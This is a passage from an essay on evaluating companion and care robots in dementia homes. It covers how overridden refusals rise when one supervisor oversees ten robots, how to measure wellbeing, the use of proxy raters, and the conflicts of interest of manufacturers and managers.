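| Refusals | 60 | 200 |
| Refusals that the robots don't recognise | 18 | 60 |
| Unrecognised refusals that the supervisor catches | 15 | 12 |
| Refusals overridden | 3 (5%) | 48 (24%) |

The robots are as good at recognising refusals as before, but the supervisor now misses most of their mistakes, so a robot stays against a resident's wishes 48 times a month instead of three. The manager sees only the first four rows, where the robots appear more productive and appear to need a quarter as much correction per visit.

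An observer who watched every tenth visit could eventually discover this. In the first month, the observer would see about six refusals and probably none that the robot overrode. In the second month, they would see about 20 refusals, including perhaps five that the robot overrode. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the observer would need to watch many more visits.

Rehearsals would be faster. Suppose a colleague plays a resident and silently turns away from the robot a dozen times each month. The supervisor would probably catch about ten of these refusals when overseeing three robots, but only two or three when overseeing ten. The home could also ask residents, "The last time you wanted it to go, did it go?" This takes a minute per resident and needs no equipment.

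An average wellbeing score would probably miss the problem, at least in the first month. If half of the 48 unwelcome visits went to the same four people, each would have had six, but their distress would hardly change the home's average. The home should therefore look at individual residents, starting with those who refuse most often. The test of understanding might give an earlier warning if some residents can't show how to make the robot leave. Records of time with carers would show a different harm, for instance if the manager used the extra robots as a reason to cut the evening shift.

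One remedy is to go back to three robots. Another is to have the robots leave whenever it is unclear whether the resident wants them there. This would cut short some visits that residents wanted, but calling a robot back is easier for them than getting rid of it. If the robots then missed very few refusals, one person might be able to supervise ten.

### Measuring something as vague as wellbeing

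A manager might reply that interventions are at least easy to count, while wellbeing is vague and depends on many things besides the robot. A resident may be miserable because of the weather or a new medicine.

This is a good reason to have a comparison group, like the one Moyle and colleagues gave a disabled Paro seal. Bad weather affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The researchers concluded that a soft toy may be an effective choice for homes with limited resources, and that Paro should not replace staff time but may help when staff are busy elsewhere.

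The objection is stronger for a single home, because small benefits are hard to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in pleasure between Paro and usual care. It needs about 45 in each group for a difference as large as the one in how much residents looked at the seal. A home with 40 residents can't run either trial. It should rely on published research to learn whether a kind of robot tends to improve wellbeing, and use its own records to check for overridden refusals and lost time with carers.

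Staff can test the robot's effect on one resident by alternating weeks with and without it and checking whether her sleep or appetite changes. They should stop the test if taking the robot away upsets her.

### When others answer for a person with dementia

In both Paro trials, other people judged how the residents were doing. A care worker who is glad of a quiet hour may believe that the residents enjoyed it too. In Inoue and colleagues' trial, the same person rated both the residents' symptoms and the burden on staff, so relief about one could have influenced the rating of the other. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, a 2014 study that Paro's developer co-wrote, mentions the possibility of observer bias.

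The best argument for these proxies is that relying only on people's own answers may be worse. Residents in Moyle and colleagues' trial scored about 7 out of 30 on average in a test of cognition, so many of them probably couldn't have described how they had felt over the past fortnight. A trial that accepted only self-reports would leave out people with severe dementia, who may be least able to protect themselves from an unwelcome robot.

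A resident who can't describe the past fortnight can still show what she wants now, by choosing between a robot seal and a magazine or by pushing the seal away. Researchers should count these choices as answers. They can ask care workers about things they can see, such as sleep and appetite, and separately ask a relative whether the resident seems to like the robot. If the relative and the care worker disagree, the report should include both answers, because an average would hide the disagreement.

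### Evaluators with a stake in the result

Companies and inventors often help test their own robots. Takanori Shibata, who developed Paro and is technical director of the company Intelligent System, is a co-author of the 2026 trial. The registry entry for the DREAM clinic trial lists SoftBank Robotics, which made NAO at the time of the trial, as a collaborator. An evaluator who earns money from a robot may choose measures it is likely to do well on, such as engagement, without falsifying anything.

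Manufacturers should have some part in these studies, since they know how the robot works and can supply it. Shibata lent five robot seals to Moyle and colleagues, whose work had funding from Australia's national health research council. They still published the finding that the robot was no better than a soft toy except at encouraging engagement. Inoue and colleagues state that Shibata had no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data. Most importantly, someone without a stake in the outcome should choose the measures and analyse the results.

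Public registration also helps, because outsiders can compare the plan with the outcome and ask about any differences. For example, the DREAM registry entry and the 2020 paper by Billing and colleagues both describe eight treatment sessions, but David and colleagues' summary gives 12. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, such as a different way of counting.

Managers and supervisors, like manufacturers, have an interest in the result. A manager who persuaded the owners to buy ten robots will want them to succeed, and a supervisor who counts overridden refusals is counting their own mistakes. Two homes could avoid this conflict of interest at little cost by swapping one care worker each for a day every month to watch visits, run the rehearsals and talk to residents. The visiting worker should give the results to the residents and their families as well as to the manager.
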